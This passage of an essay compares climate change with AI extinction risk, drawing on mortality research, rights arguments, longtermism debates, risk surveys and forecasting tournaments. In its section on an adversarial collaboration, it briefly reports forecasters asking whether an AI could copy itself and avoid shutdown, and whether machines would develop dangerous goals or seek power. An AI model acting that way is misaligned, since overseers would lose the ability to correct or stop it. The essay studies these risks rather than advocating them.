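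Anyone deciding what to work on can avoid this problem by asking how much each effort would reduce the risk. Halstead thinks that working directly on relations between nuclear powers would do more to prevent a great war than cutting emissions would. That seems likely, since most causes of war have little to do with the climate. But each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided also slightly reduces heat, hunger and flooding, whether or not there is a war.

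## Why climate change can come first without threatening extinction

Many people who put climate change first don't expect it to kill everyone. They cite the people it already kills, the injustice of who suffers most, human rights, the loss of other species, or how well people understand the remedy. Someone can accept one of these reasons and reject the others.

### Deaths now and deaths by 2100

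The newest figures on present harm come from the Lancet Countdown, a yearly assessment of climate change and health by 146 researchers. According to Mail & Guardian's *Climate change puts SA’s young and old at greater risk* (2026), the researchers link heat to an average of 540,800 deaths a year between 2016 and 2023, and attribute about 369,900 of them to human-caused climate change. Heat-related deaths reached 710,000 in 2023, the highest number on record. In 2025 heat also cost people about 573 billion potential work hours, worth $1.07 trillion in income.

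These deaths don't depend on a forecast about any technology. Cutting emissions will almost certainly make the world slightly cooler, whereas someone who pays for research on AI safety may learn in 2080 that the machines were never dangerous or that the research made no difference. This is a good reason for anyone who distrusts small probabilities of enormous losses to start with climate change.

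But the certainty of its harm isn't enough to rank climate change first. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization (WHO), so someone who mainly wants to prevent certain, present deaths might start with malaria. The heat figures also leave out the people saved by milder winters. Qi Zhao and colleagues estimated in 2021 that cold contributed to about 4.6 million deaths a year between 2000 and 2019, and heat to about 490,000. Over that period, cold's share of all deaths fell by 0.51 percentage points, while heat's share rose by 0.21. Better heating and medicine may explain part of the fall, and hot, poor countries have few cold deaths for warming to prevent.

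Forecasts for the rest of the century vary widely. In 2014 the WHO expected about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from undernutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. Only 38,000 of these were heat deaths, about a tenth of the number the Lancet Countdown already attributes to climate change. The WHO figure is lower partly because it covers only older people.

In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), R. Daniel Bressler combined published estimates of temperature-related deaths with a standard economic model of the climate. He projected 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warms by 4.1°C, and 9 million if fast cuts in emissions hold warming to 2.4°C. His estimates of the effect of an extra tonne of carbon dioxide range from a net reduction in deaths, because fewer people die of cold, to three times as many deaths as in his central estimate. He did not count deaths from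 floods, hunger, infectious disease or war.

Tamma Carleton and colleagues (2022) used death records from 40 countries to estimate how far people adapt to heat as they get richer. They found that very high emissions would raise the world's death rate in 2100 by about 73 per 100,000 people, roughly the present rate for all infectious diseases combined. In a world of 10 billion people, that would be 7.3 million deaths a year. Current policies lead to much less warming than very high emissions would, so the likely number is much lower.

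Economists disagree even more about lost income. Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus (2024) added up the damage that other studies had found. Marshall Burke and colleagues (2015) compared each country's growth in its hotter and cooler years. In a 2024 working paper, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig instead compared years when the whole world was hotter or cooler, because global temperature is more closely related to storms and other extreme weather than a country's own temperature is.

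| Study | Estimated loss of world income |
|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 3.1% at 3°C of warming |
| Burke and colleagues | 23% in 2100 with very high emissions |
| Bilal and Känzig | 12% for each extra 1°C |

The problems with another well-known estimate are a reason to treat all of these with caution. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz and colleagues predicted in *Nature* that climate change would reduce world income by 19 per cent by mid-century. They retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results. Their corrected estimate was 17 per cent, but its range had widened from 11–29 to 6–31 per cent.

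All these losses are relative to a future that would otherwise be richer than today. If income per person grows by 2 per cent a year until 2100, it will more than quadruple, and a loss of 20 per cent would still leave people about three and a half times as rich as they are now. This makes economic collapse look unlikely, but we can infer little from it about people whose incomes don't grow.

### Responsibility and rights

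Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people and produces about 4 per cent of its carbon dioxide. Yet Mail & Guardian reports that heat in 2025 cost Africans potential income equal to 3.2 per cent of the continent's economy, compared with 0.2 per cent in Europe. Many people think a duty to stop harming others is stricter than a duty to help them. A factory owner whose waste is poisoning a village can't excuse himself by giving money to a charity that does more good elsewhere instead of buying a filter. If rich countries are in the same position, they should cut their emissions even if the money could save more lives in another way.

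One difficulty is that people can repair an injustice in several ways. If the villagers would rather have a hospital than a filter, the owner might owe them a hospital. Poor countries could likewise ask for cheap electricity, flood defences or cash instead of faster emissions cuts in Europe. The argument also applies only to those who caused the harm. A Kenyan farmer who has emitted almost nothing could accept all of it and still work on preventing nuclear war. And the same argument applies to AI companies if their products endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

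The philosopher Simon Caney argued in 2010 that climate change violates rights to life, health and subsistence. If he is right, governments can't justify the harm by showing that other people gain more than the victims lose. Courts have accepted part of this argument. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the rights of a group of older women by doing too little about climate change. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that countries have a legal duty to protect the climate.

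Parfit's *non-identity problem* makes it harder to extend this argument to people born much later. Energy policy affects where people live and work, and so whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or so, almost everyone alive would be a different person if the policy had been different. Someone born into a hotter world in 2150 could not complain that an earlier government's policy had made her worse off, because without it she would not have existed. Defenders of rights answer that she can still have a right to safe water, and that those who knowingly made it unsafe have wronged her even if her life is worth living.

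That seems reasonable, but it doesn't put climate change above extinction, because a war or a machine that killed everyone would violate the same rights of 8 billion people. To put climate change first, someone who relies on rights would have to add that a violation already under way takes precedence over a possible one, or that the people committing it have a special duty to stop.

### The loss of other species

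In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth spending his final hours destroying every animal and plant he can. Nobody will ever miss them, yet most people feel that he does something wrong. If they are right, other species matter for their own sake, and a ranking that includes only human lives leaves out some of the damage from climate change.

Mark Urban estimated the size of that damage in *Climate change extinctions* (2024), which combined 485 studies. At 2.7°C of warming, close to where current policies lead, climate change would threaten about one species in twenty with extinction. At 5.4°C, it would threaten nearly a third. These extinctions would be permanent even if humanity recovered from everything else.

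However, climate change is not yet the main threat to wildlife. A 2019 assessment by the UN-backed panel on biodiversity ranked land clearing, changes in sea use, and hunting and fishing above it. Someone who cares most about species might therefore put protecting forests first. Valuing nature for itself also conflicts with concern for humanity, because many wild species would do better if people died out. Few people would welcome human extinction for that reason, so most of those who value nature for itself must be weighing it against human lives. Routley's example doesn't show how much weight nature should get.

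### A problem that people know how to solve

Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who chairs the board behind the Lancet Countdown's *2026 Report* (2026), said that what was missing was "not evidence, but the political will to act on it". Governments know which power stations to replace, and can measure whether emissions are falling. The Lancet Countdown credits action since 2016 with lowering projected warming by 2100 from 3–3.5°C to 2.6–3.4°C. These ranges overlap so much that the improvement may be small, but progress can be measured, whereas nobody can yet measure how much a year of AI safety research reduces the risk of extinction.

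The usual objection is that such a well-understood problem already attracts many people and a lot of money, so one more person makes less difference. Yudkowsky made this argument to John Baez, a mathematical physicist who interviewed him in 2010. Baez, who was thinking of leaving pure mathematics to work on environmental problems, asked what would happen if AI arrived too late to help with them, and whether he should then concentrate on short-term solutions.

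Yudkowsky answered that the timing of AI shouldn't decide the matter. In a passage quoted in *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, an online discussion of the interview, he compared a future in which 95 per cent of today's species survive the century with one in which 80 per cent do. He thought this difference was very small compared with that between a universe full of worthwhile life and one without any. He also cited an experiment in which people offered about the same amount, between $78 and $88, to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil. He concluded that people's feelings are a poor guide to the size of a problem.

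The second part of his answer was that millions of people were working on the environment and hardly anyone was working on making AI safe. He said he might have recommended environmental work if ten people had been doing it and millions had been working on AI. AI safety is far less neglected now, which weakens this part of the argument. But the funding gap remained large for years. Around 2021, philanthropists were giving between $5 billion and $9 billion a year to climate work, and about $200 million to the causes that longtermists favoured.

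One participant in the discussion pointed out that warming also affects the risk of extinction, since anything that disrupts society does. Yudkowsky had said in the interview that such an indirect effect would be worth only a fraction of a direct one. This is probably true for someone choosing a career, but the wide range of estimates for indirect risk suggests that nobody knows how small the fraction is.

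Baez was partly persuaded, and wrote that the interview had helped him decide against environmentalism "in the customary sense". According to the extracts in *What To Do*, he chose the Azimuth Project, which included new mathematics for complex networks, and admitted it might fail completely. He also said he might prefer a high chance of doing a little good to a tiny chance of doing a great deal, and that neither preference has to be irrational.

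Another participant objected that anyone who chooses consistently must be maximising the expected value of something. Baez answered that the theorem behind this claim assumes a person has a known list of options and can rank them, and that people changing careers have no such list. His answer explains why a careful person might accept Yudkowsky's numbers and still not follow his advice, though it doesn't show that climate work is better.

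### Émile Torres and the "mere ripples"

Comparisons like Yudkowsky's anger some critics of *longtermism*, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Émile P. Torres argued that counting enormous future populations makes even terrible climate damage look minor. Bostrom had estimated that 10²³ people could live in the Virgo Supercluster. Torres pointed out that helping 0.00000000001 per cent of them would help 10 billion people, ten times the number helped by lifting a billion people out of poverty today.

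Torres supported the charge with quotations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, had said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario". Bostrom had described wars, plagues and earthquakes as "mere ripples" in the history of life, and a collapse of civilisation from which humanity recovers as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had written that, in evaluating actions, "short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers".

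Torres saw this as a convenient excuse for the rich. Thiel, for instance, said in 2014 that people were thinking far too much about climate change and far too little about AI. The essay also quotes a 2013 thesis by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which suggests that saving a life in a rich country may matter more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and so have more influence on the future. Since poor countries suffer most from warming, this view would make climate damage count for even less.

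Longtermists reply that the quotations should be read in context. Bostrom first said that past disasters were tragic for the people affected, and called them ripples only in relation to "the big picture". Right after the line about a misstep, he wrote that perhaps people should view both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Greaves and MacAskill were working out what follows from particular moral assumptions. Beckstead compared the two lives "other things being equal", but in practice a donation can save many more lives in a poor country. As a student, he gave part of his small income to charities working in poor countries.

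*Remarks about longtermism*, a response to Torres's essay on the subject in Aeon, argues that Torres confuses longtermism with one kind of technological utopianism. It concedes that early proponents may have overemphasized those utopian ideas. Longtermists also point out that they advise on where the next dollar should go, and that most of them would like society as a whole to spend more on climate change.

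Counting future lives makes climate change far more important than it would otherwise be. Suppose there are 10¹⁴ lives to come, a figure Greaves and MacAskill use in one example. On Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 risk, climate change threatens an expected 100 billion of them, more than a thousand times the 83 million deaths in Bressler's worse projection. It looks small only in comparison with AI, because Ord thinks the risk from AI is a hundred times larger.

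But counting future lives makes some responses to climate change look minor. A cooling centre in Karachi may save thousands of people from heat and have no noticeable effect on the risk of extinction. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, cutting that risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. Torres is right that a longtermist who trusts such calculations should nearly always choose the tiny reduction in risk, and reading the quotations in context doesn't change that. Someone who finds this unacceptable can reject the total view, or hold that no number of possible future lives can outweigh people's duties to those they are harming now.

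### Bill Gates's three truths

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gives climate change a lower priority than many campaigners do, and his argument doesn't mention the far future. In *Three tough truths about climate*, Gates (2025) told delegates to that year's UN climate conference not to cut money for health and development to fight warming. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn lists his three truths: climate change will not end civilisation, temperature is not the best measure of progress, and health and prosperity are the strongest defences. PBS's *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions* reports that he wanted leaders to ask whether the limited money for climate was being spent on the right things.

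Gates still supports cutting emissions. He founded a company that invests in clean energy, and in the memo he calls for more innovation until clean products cost no more than polluting ones. His case for health and prosperity rests partly on research by the Climate Impact Lab, the group behind the death-rate study by Carleton and colleagues. He wrote that the lab's projected death toll from climate change falls by more than half when researchers account for economic growth in poor countries.

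Gates also told reporters that he would accept an extra 0.1°C of warming to eradicate malaria. Bressler's two projections differ by 74 million deaths and 1.7°C, so each extra 0.1°C causes about 4.4 million deaths by 2100 on average. Malaria kills that many people in just over seven years. Even if warming killed five times as many people as Bressler projects, Gates would be right about this trade.

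However, nobody is offering such an exchange. Worland (2025) wrote in Time that the memo had "ignited a firestorm". A panel of climate scientists responded at short notice in a webinar, Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo*. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, told the New York Times that Gates had set up a false choice between climate action and aid to the poor, and that opponents of climate action would misuse his words. President Trump did so almost at once, announcing that Gates had admitted to being completely wrong about climate change. Gates said this was a misreading.

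The events of 2025 also support Oppenheimer's first point. The United States closed its main foreign aid agency and began to leave the Paris Agreement that year, and the money it saved on the climate did not go to clinics. Gates's argument is much stronger when one fund has to divide a fixed sum between climate and health, as some development banks do.

Not every expert disagreed with him. In his response, *Three Tough Truths About Climate* (2025), the Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme restated the three truths in his own terms. He regards climate change as a real but relative risk and global temperature as a poor target for policy, and he would prefer a wider set of goals, such as the UN's goals for health, education and poverty. Replacing the temperature target is risky because health and incomes can improve for decades while carbon dioxide builds up, and later generations can't easily remove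 it. A government that judged itself only by present welfare might not notice the problem until it was too expensive to fix.

### Waiting for AI to solve it

Another reason many people who fear a late singularity rank climate change lower is that they expect AI to deal with it. Notaro gave this as one of the reasons for his 2009 vote. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. According to Current Affairs, Tallinn said in a podcast that if people get AI right, the other risks "become much more manageable". On this view, each year that AI is delayed adds warming that it could have prevented.

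As a rough calculation, suppose that an AI would stop all emissions on the day it arrived. Delaying it by ten years would then add about 0.2°C of warming, using UNEP's figure of 0.1°C for every five years of emissions. At Bressler's average rate, that would cause about 9 million deaths by 2100, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the number of people now alive. If the delay reduced the risk of extinction by more than a tenth of a percentage point, it would prevent more deaths than the extra warming would cause, even without counting future generations. The calculation leaves out AI's other possible effects, such as curing diseases, so it counts only against the claim that climate change is a reason to hurry.

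A real AI would also take much longer to have this effect. It would have to find remedies much better than solar panels, batteries and nuclear power, and people would have to pay for them, build them and accept them. Nobody has a serious estimate of what a superintelligence could do about emissions. The published figures are for AI that already exists or soon will:

- The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, about 5 per cent of those from energy.
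- The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI could cut them by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, through better power grids, electric cars and substitutes for meat.
- Boston Consulting Group, in work with Google, put the possible saving at 5 to 10 per cent of world emissions by 2030, a figure based on its experience with clients.

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in 2026, estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, "if barriers to wider uptake are overcome". Energy companies said the largest barrier was a lack of staff with digital skills. But faster economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent, which would cancel between about a third and all of the saving.

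The uses in these estimates also don't need a superintelligence. A factory can use today's software to waste less heat, and a pause in training more powerful systems would not stop it from doing so. Someone who wants these savings should worry about slow adoption, which is a different problem from a late singularity.

AI also adds to emissions. In *Interview with Micah Zarin*, Baez (2026) regretted forgetting to say that present-day AI wastes a lot of energy. The IEA expects data centres, which run AI along with much of the rest of the internet, to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year, but people are using AI more. Making a video or running an agent can also take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

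Data centres are still a small part of the problem. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world electricity use at 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, so data centres used about 1.7 per cent of it. Their electricity use is expected to grow over five years by less than half the amount the agency expects world demand to grow in 2026 alone. The agency projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2 per cent of emissions from electricity. On these figures, AI could prevent more emissions than it causes, but only if people use it for that, whereas data centres will need power whatever people use them for.

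The obstacle to stopping climate change may be political rather than technical. According to the Lancet Countdown, clean energy has grown faster than experts expected since 2016, yet emissions have still reached new records. Suppose an AI designed a machine that could remove carbon dioxide from the air for $100 a tonne, much less than present machines cost. Removing one year's emissions of about 40 billion tonnes would still cost $4 trillion, more than 3 per cent of the world's income. Governments would have to agree on who should pay, and they have been having much the same argument since the 1990s.

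Optimists can answer that good technology changes politics. Chemical companies resisted limits on the gases that were destroying the ozone layer until they expected to profit from substitutes, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases down. Clean energy that cost almost nothing would weaken opposition to cutting emissions in the same way, although countries that depend on selling oil would still be worse off.

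Low costs can also create new disputes. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cost only a few billion dollars a year, so a single country could afford to do it. Russia might want a warmer world than India does, and better cooling technology would not resolve that disagreement. An AI could overrule either country only if someone gave it power over governments, which would be close to the world state that Thiel fears.

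## How far the disagreement is about probabilities and how far about values

People can disagree about the worst future because they expect different things to happen or because they care about different things. Opinion surveys rarely separate the two, because they record which danger people choose but not why.

### What leaders and the public choose

Each year the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, surveys people in business, universities, governments and charities about global risks. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses 1,302 responses from August and September 2025. One question asked respondents to pick, from 33 risks, the one "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". The answers rank the risks by probability. Another question asked them to score the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten. The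 table shows how some of the risks ranked.

| Risk | Most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation (such as sanctions and tariffs) | 1st | 1st | 19th |
| Extreme weather | 3rd | 4th | 1st |
| Economic downturn | 6th | 11th | 24th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13th | 24th | 3rd |

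The severity scores probably also partly reflect how likely respondents think each risk is. Critical change to Earth systems, which includes the collapse of ice sheets, rises from 24th place in the two-year list to 3rd over the longer period, though a collapse would be about equally bad whenever it began. The World Economic Forum takes AI's low place in the two-year list to mean that respondents see the harm as distant, or as part of other risks such as misinformation.

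AI came 8th as the most likely crisis of 2026 but 30th for severity over two years. Votes for the most likely crisis were spread over so many risks that 4 per cent of respondents, about 50 people, were enough to put AI eighth. Even if they hold strong views, so few people hardly affect an average score, which is how severity was ranked.

The list of risks also shapes the result. Climate change appears several times, as extreme weather, changes to Earth systems and shortages of food and water, while a single entry for AI covers everything from lost jobs to human extinction. No entry describes a late singularity. The closest is an economic downturn, which includes long stagnation and ranked 24th over the ten-year period. Respondents could suggest a missing risk, but few people would think of a late singularity unprompted. The scoring also limits how strongly respondents can express their views,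 since someone who thinks extinction is a million times worse than a recession can score it at most seven times as high.

The respondents were not representative of the world's population, since 38 per cent worked in business and 37 per cent lived in Europe. In a separate survey, the Forum asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 countries which five risks were most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country within two years. An economic downturn came first in Brazil, Canada and Belgium. AI came fifth in Belgium, but neither AI nor extreme weather was among the top five in Brazil or Canada.

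Few polls of the general public cover both AI and climate change, and the best ones are several years old. For the Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll, Gallup interviewed about 125,000 people in 121 countries in 2021. About 67 per cent said climate change was a serious threat to people in their country over the next 20 years. Asked about AI over the same period, 28 per cent said it would mostly do harm and 39 per cent said it would mostly help. The climate question had no positive option like "mostly help", so the gap between 67 and 28 per cent is larger than the difference in concern.

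For *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked more than 2,400 American adults which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42 per cent, and AI came last among the five named threats with 4 per cent, behind climate change, an asteroid and a pandemic. Yet 51 per cent of the same sample supported a pause in some kinds of AI research, and 25 per cent opposed it. People can want a government to act on a danger they think fairly unlikely, especially if they expect to lose little from the action.

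### AI researchers on extinction and speed

AI researchers put the probability of extinction by AI much higher than the risk most people would accept from an aeroplane or a medicine. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The survey used several versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and different researchers received different versions.

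| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19% |

Disaster from an inability to control AI can't be more likely than disaster from advances in AI generally, because the first is one form of the second. But the researchers' median estimate was twice as high when the question named this cause, presumably because a specific story makes a disaster easier to imagine. The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates.

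Grace and colleagues also asked the researchers which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. This question is the closest the survey comes to ranking priorities, and the researchers were almost evenly divided on it.

The two results are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance might want faster progress because she cares most about people who are now ill, because she thinks that going slower would not make AI safer, or because she fears that a less careful country would catch up. Only the first reason is about values. The published answers don't show how many researchers had each reason.

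The forecasts are not very stable. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later journal version of the survey, that researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. In a smaller survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. The wording probably didn't cause the change, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions as identical to those in earlier rounds. But when the researchers considered occupations instead of tasks, they gave full automation an even chance only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be much closer.

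The survey took place in October 2023, before most AI systems now in use existed. About 15 per cent of invited researchers took part. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but people who worry about AI could still have been more willing to answer than colleagues of the same age and specialism.

### Forecasters who argued for months

If people disagree mainly because they have heard different evidence, their views should move closer once they share it. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of experts on particular risks and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about the next year or two. Participants could win money both for accuracy and for persuading others.

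In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The first two rows of the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the rest from the tournament's detailed results.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
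| A catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the size of the risks than about their order. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone, but the experts' estimates for both risks were seven or eight times the superforecasters'. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that a general expectation about how dangerous the world is explains part of the disagreement, since knowledge about AI would not obviously raise someone's estimate for smallpox.

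Even the ranking of the risks depends on how bad an outcome has to be to count. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. They therefore ranked nuclear war first as a possible cause of 800 million deaths, but AI first as a possible cause of human extinction. The tournament has no comparable forecast for extinction through climate change, so its results don't show whether AI or warming is more dangerous.

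Few participants changed their minds. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, since no one expects to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. It also found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were. Participants who discussed the announcement online gave practical reasons, such as a lack of time, replies that took a week to arrive, and hasty notes from anonymous teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

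The choice of experts may also have raised their estimates. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and the movement has taken extinction seriously for years. But attending such a meeting is not evidence that their concern about extinction is mistaken.

Accuracy so far gives little reason to prefer either group's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The experts and the superforecasters did about equally well, and both did much better than the educated public. Both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. These shared mistakes are a reason to worry more about the climate and less about a late singularity, though three years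 of results are weak evidence about 2100.

The public's figures are even less reliable than these in one respect. In a related survey, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. The odds version also included examples of very rare events, which may explain part of the effect. Even so, this is a serious problem for polls in which the typical person gives extinction a 5 per cent chance, because many people may mean "unlikely" and choose a number that seems to fit. The effect is probably smaller for experts, who have often settled on a figure beforehand, but nobody had tested this when the results came out.

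In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism community had suggested them. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

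According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused these changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap.

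The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups. The worried participants mostly chose questions about whether researchers could make AI safe, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or real examples of machines seeking power.

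The two groups agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass humans at almost all economically useful thinking by 2100. The worried group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force in the world in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

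Much of the dispute is about time, but the groups also disagreed about how often machines would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. On these questions, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. The worried group also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps more than the sceptics did.

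All of these are disagreements about facts or how to judge them. The studies specified the outcome and asked only how likely it was, so participants with opposite views about the value of future lives could have given the same answer.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics also argue that attention to extinction comes at the expense of people whom AI is already harming. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public discussion of extreme risks, replies that *Nature* lacked the comparable expertise needed to dismiss the fears of leading AI scientists. It also argues that a danger this large deserves serious attention even if its probability is low. This expected-value argument leaves open whether that attention takes anything away from people already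 being harmed.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for such a distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact of those outcomes would be.

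The headlines about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of the impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result. In the larger third experiment, these ratings rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance.

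This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't reduce people's other worries, at least for the few minutes that the experiments covered. Newspapers and research funders are in a different position because their space and budgets are limited. The headlines also compared two kinds of harm from AI, so the results don't show whether fear of AI reduces concern about the climate.

The ratings for likelihood and impact correspond closely to rankings by probability and severity. Participants thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses much more likely than existential ones, but gave both about the same score for impact. Few people can really believe that biased software would be as bad as the end of humanity. They may have found it hard to imagine extinction without also thinking it unlikely, or the scale, which stopped at 10, may have been too short to show the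 difference.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure. An effective message need not be about the greatest danger, so a campaigner who ranks extinction first could still reasonably talk about jobs.

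### One set of figures, three rankings

A worked example can show which disagreements change a ranking. The inputs are invented, apart from the present population and death rate.

- AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.
- Climate change will kill 100 million people.
- Superintelligence will arrive ten years later than it could have.
- About 170,000 people die every day, and 8.2 billion are alive.
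- If humanity survives, 10¹⁶ more people could live.

At the present rate, about 620 million people die every ten years. If a superintelligence would have prevented all these deaths, delaying it by ten years means losing those lives. A 5 per cent chance of killing 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of 410 million lives, or 500 trillion if future lives count too.

| Assumptions | Extinction | Ten-year delay | Climate change | Largest loss |
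|---|---|---|---|---|
| All possible future lives count | 500 trillion | 620 million | 100 million | Extinction |
| Only deaths count | 410 million | 620 million | 100 million | Delay |
| Only deaths count, and superintelligence would have prevented none | 410 million | 0 | 100 million | Extinction |
| Only deaths count, and the extinction risk is 1% | 82 million | 620 million | 100 million | Delay |
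| Both of these changes | 82 million | 0 | 100 million | Climate change |

The second row differs from the first only in a value. The expected events are the same, but people who would never be born no longer count as a loss. The later rows keep that value and change only the factual assumptions. Climate change ranks as worst only when both factual assumptions change, because otherwise either extinction or delay is still worse.

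(If the 10¹⁶ lives would be spread over a billion years, a ten-year delay also loses about 100 million of them, which is too few to affect the order.)

For someone who counts only deaths, the ranking depends heavily on the exact probabilities. Extinction ranks as worse than the delay if its probability exceeds about 7.6 per cent, so Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI would put extinction first, if all of that risk were extinction. Extinction ranks below climate change if its probability is less than about 1.2 per cent. The delay is worse than climate change only if superintelligence would have prevented at least 16 per cent of the deaths.

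The two groups of forecasters fall on opposite sides of the second threshold. If every existential catastrophe they forecast meant extinction, the worried group's 20 per cent would amount to 1.64 billion expected deaths, and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent to about 10 million. Two people who count only deaths could therefore disagree about whether AI or climate change is worse only because they trust different groups. If they also counted all future lives, they would agree that AI is worse, since even 0.12 per cent of 10¹⁶ lives is 12 trillion.

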